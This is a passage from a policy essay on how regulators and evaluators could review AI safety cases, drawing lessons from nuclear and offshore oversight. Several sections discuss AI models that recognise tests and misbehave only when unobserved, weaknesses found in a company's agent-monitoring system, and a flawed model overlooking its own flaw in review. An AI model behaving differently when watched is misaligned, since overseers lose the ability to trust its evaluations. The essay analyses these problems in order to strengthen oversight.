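Rotation would be difficult for METR. Six people at each of four companies would take up 24 of its 27 technical staff. OpenAI might also hesitate to admit someone who had just spent a year learning Anthropic's secrets and might later return there. A government could train a larger pool of inspectors and bind them to secrecy by law.

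Short visits avoid some of these problems. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production systems, though METR hasn't verified this.

### Shorter cases in a standard form

Nuclear sites have made long cases more manageable. The Hazards Forum describes digital safety cases at Britain's Low Level Waste Repository, in which a change to one system carries through to the others. Sellafield, in Cumbria, presents its supporting evidence at three levels of depth for three audiences. The main difficulty is version control, because an assessor needs a fixed document to judge while the operator keeps updating it.

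Length has so far been less of a problem for AI safety cases. At three minutes a page, a 600-page offshore case takes 30 hours to read, while the roughly 60 pages of Anthropic's misalignment argument take three hours. Reviewers of AI cases have had more trouble with what the documents leave out.

A standard form could help with that. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain, among other things:

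- the decision that the case supports;
- a definition of the harm it rules out;
- a description of the whole system, including any tools and memory the model has;
- who will use the model, for what, and under what oversight;
- how long the case stays valid, and what behaviour would invalidate it sooner.

A developer that already has this information would need little extra time to write it down. If the developer doesn't have it, the reviewer learns that on the first day instead of in the third month.

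Barrett and colleagues also discuss building much of a safety case from a library of reusable arguments. An expert could check an argument about a particular monitoring method once, and later reviewers would only have to check that it applied to the model under review. But a form or library can also preserve a mistake. If it omitted a danger, every developer could use it correctly and nobody would notice the omission.

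### Refusing without having to prove danger

The power to reject a safety case for a bad argument is especially useful to regulators who know less than the operator. They only have to find a flaw in the argument, whereas proving danger would require knowing something the operator doesn't know or won't admit.

Barrett's team found important gaps in DeepMind's argument but did not show that the model was dangerous. Those gaps would have been enough for an offshore regulator to send the case back, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would have let DeepMind go ahead.

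A regulator that refuses cases with serious gaps will hold up some safe systems. Suppose it receives 20 AI cases a year, four of them have serious gaps, and only one of those four describes a dangerous model. If each refusal causes a delay costing $100 million, refusing all four costs $400 million. That is worthwhile if the dangerous model would have done more than $400 million of damage on average, and if the delay leads the developer to fix it. Barrett's team set their threshold for severe harm at $1 billion.

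No AI reviewer has this power yet, since even the European Commission doesn't approve models beforehand. A new law would also have to specify which decision the regulator can block. DeepMind's safety case concerned use inside the company, which a regulator that could block only public releases would have been unable to stop.

### A safe way for staff to speak

Employees and contractors supplied some of the best information about both Goliat and TEPCO. When NOPSEMA's inspectors visit a platform, they meet its health and safety representatives, who speak for the workforce. The agency's *Policies* includes one on consultants who assist these representatives. A representative who suspects that a valve is too slow might therefore get technical help before raising the concern.

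This is one of the measures that require the least work from the regulator, which mainly has to answer messages and follow them up. But the follow-up matters, as the warnings about Goliat showed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. When only a dozen people know about a problem in a training run, the company can guess who reported it, so protection from dismissal matters more than anonymity. The dispute over the three dismissals at OpenAI also shows why staff need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator.

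Evaluators' contracts should not undo this protection. OpenAI partly undoes it by limiting what Apollo may publish from conversations with employees, although Apollo could still use an employee's warning to decide what to investigate.

### Should the evidence be public?

A regulator that publishes safety cases can get help from people it doesn't employ. Barrett's team could review DeepMind's case only because DeepMind had published it.

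Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Because methods are unsettled, good scores on companies' tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them.
2. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for an auditor to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.
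3. Evaluators are therefore doing something closer to science than to auditing. They have to think of ways a model might be dangerous and then look for evidence.
4. Other scientists should be able to examine that evidence. They may have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult questions.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. And everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly.

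Developers keep some information secret because it would help people misuse a model or help competitors. Revealing the details of a test can also spoil it, because a developer could train the next model on the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, and that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly.

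The Canadian government guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, recommends that evaluators publish their methods, which version of the system they tested, and their sources of error. They may withhold details that would enable misuse, compromise safety or make the test invalid. The guide doesn't list commercial harm as a reason to withhold details.

However, commercial harm was one of the two reasons White gave MPs for Anthropic's redactions. The other was that the information could speed up competitors. Cotra's first benefit rests on the same expectation that competitors will read the evidence and use it. This makes everyone safer if they copy a better way to monitor AI agents, but it speeds up the race if they copy a faster way to train models.

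Much of the evidence can be sorted by whether publishing it would help competitors. A developer can usually publish a failed safety test, or weaknesses in its monitoring that it has since fixed, without revealing how to build a better model. The November assessment was a harder case because Anthropic redacted estimates of its algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are good evidence about how fast AI is improving itself but also valuable to competitors. White's objection is strong in that case, and Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out.

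*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests limiting the abuse of redactions by having the company publish a narrow policy on what it may redact. Outside experts without conflicts of interest would then review the redactions and say publicly whether they followed the policy and whether they hid key evidence. Those experts should not include an evaluator that needs the company's goodwill. METR itself notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

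Each extra reader makes a leak more likely. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an obvious target, so it needs to spend money on security as well as on experts.

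### AI tools that help reviewers read

An AI tool can read a whole safety case, whereas an assessor has time to read only part of it closely. The tool can also compare documents, and could have listed the discrepancies between TEPCO's English and Japanese inspection reports in minutes.

On the earlier assumptions, an assessor who reads two of the hypothetical platform's 12 accident events has about an 8% chance of catching a single serious flaw. If a tool reads all 12 and flags 40% of serious flaws, and the assessor recognises three-quarters of those as real, the chance rises to 30%. If the tool also raises 20 false alarms, checking them at half an hour each takes ten hours, or about a third of the time that the fees for moving a North Sea platform to the 2015 rules would buy.

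Those rates are invented, and there is little published evidence on how well such tools find flaws in real cases. The tools also can't detect a missing failure record if the documents contain no sign of it. Operators can use the same tools before submitting a case, which would remove some real mistakes, but an operator could also keep rewriting a weak passage until the tool no longer flagged it.

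Reviewers of AI companies have a further problem, because those companies make the best tools. METR analysed data using free tokens from Anthropic, so Anthropic's models probably helped to assess Anthropic. A model with a hidden flaw might overlook the same flaw in a report about itself. Reviewers can reduce this risk by repeating important analysis with another company's model and checking a sample by hand.

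### How AI differs from a platform

The older industries developed these measures for equipment that changes slowly and can't detect when it is being tested. They also had far more outside engineers to call on.

**Few AI experts work outside the companies.** This weakens verifiers and resident inspectors most, because both need many skilled people. A levy helps only if there are experts to hire. Nuclear regulators face a milder shortage. Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, writes that decades without new plants left Britain short of qualified assessors and that there is no quick fix. Bishop mainly suggests avoiding repeated work, for example by building many reactors to one design and assessing it only once.

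Every copy of an AI model is identical, so regulators in different countries could share one technical assessment, then each look at how people in their own country use the model. Barring evaluators from owning shares in AI companies would shrink the pool of experts further, because many people who understand frontier models have worked at those companies. The shortage of experts limits publication and AI tools less, because publication lets reviewers draw on people they haven't hired and AI tools let them do more with the staff they have.

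**Models change within weeks, much faster than platforms, which change over years.** A 90-day assessment takes up about 1% of a platform's 25-year life, but half of a model's life if the developer replaces it after six months. Even METR's embedded team finished late. Its review of 5 November covered models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier.

The speed of AI development weakens any measure that relies on a long review before a decision, including the power to refuse. Developers will press for an answer, and they may have a new model by the time the regulator gives one. Published evidence is also less useful by the time it appears. Resident inspectors are less affected because they don't have to start again with each model.

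Reviewers could also ask developers to leave a safety margin. DeepMind sets its alert thresholds far enough below the dangerous level that, if a model stays under them, it assumes no model it develops before the next regular test will reach that level. But if progress doubles in speed, a margin meant to last six months will last only three.

Offshore regulators save time by reviewing only what an operator has changed. This works less well for AI because further training can change a model's behaviour in areas the developer wasn't trying to change, whereas replacing a valve leaves the fire wall as it was. A reviewer might do better to assess the developer's testing process, as ONR does when it treats a flaw in a document as a sign of a flaw in the process behind it.

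**There are no agreed methods for verifying AI models.** A verifier can check a valve's closing time against a standard, but a verifier of an AI model can mostly offer only an opinion, and two good verifiers may disagree. This also makes it easier to dispute a refusal to accept a safety case. A regulator can still use a standard form to require developers to answer certain questions, but the form doesn't establish which answers are good enough.

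Cotra's case for publication is strongest for methods, because they improve when people can criticise them. Bishop describes another useful model, a nuclear industry forum called CINIF in which operators and the regulator fund research on how to assess control systems. This lets them settle general questions without delaying a project. An AI version should include independent scientists, or developers would have too much influence over the standards they must meet.

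**Some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently during one.** A valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. People do change their behaviour, and TEPCO hid cracks behind a metal plate when officials came to look.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 100 tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it recognises 80 of them, only the other 20 can expose the misbehaviour, and the chance rises to 0.95^20, or about 36%. More tests help only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

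This weakens verifiers and any AI tool that judges a model by its test results. It also makes refusal harder to use well, since a case may look sound because the model passed every test. Records of ordinary use and employees who see a model at work every day become more valuable. Staff channels remain more useful than most of the other measures despite all four differences, because an engineer who notices something strange can report it the same day without needing an agreed method.

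### Where AI is easier to review

Nobody can set fire to 30,000 platforms to see how often the shelter fails, but a reviewer can run a model 30,000 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the number of runs needed is:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

At $1 a run, that would cost $30,000. Evaluators also have shared software. METR (2026) reported in June that it had released Hawk, its platform for running tests on a very large scale, and that the intended users included at least one government unit.

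Copies of a model also make it easier to settle disagreements. Two reviewers can test the same model at the same time, change one condition and compare the results. DeepMind published the tests behind its safety case on scheming, so outsiders can repeat them on other models. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes.

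After an AI accident, investigators can examine the same model that misbehaved if the developer has kept an exact copy and records of what it did. Most of the Nimrod's wreckage, by contrast, disappeared. In July, METR set out the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. A law could require developers to keep those copies and records for several years, so that they still exist when investigators ask for them.

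Reviewers can use these advantages only if they have access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute could not make Anthropic submit its latest model when the company declined. Reviewers also need to run their tests where the developer can't read the questions, and the developer needs to know that nobody will steal the model. A secure computing facility that neither side controls alone might meet both needs, and it would probably cost less than the specialists needed to use it well.
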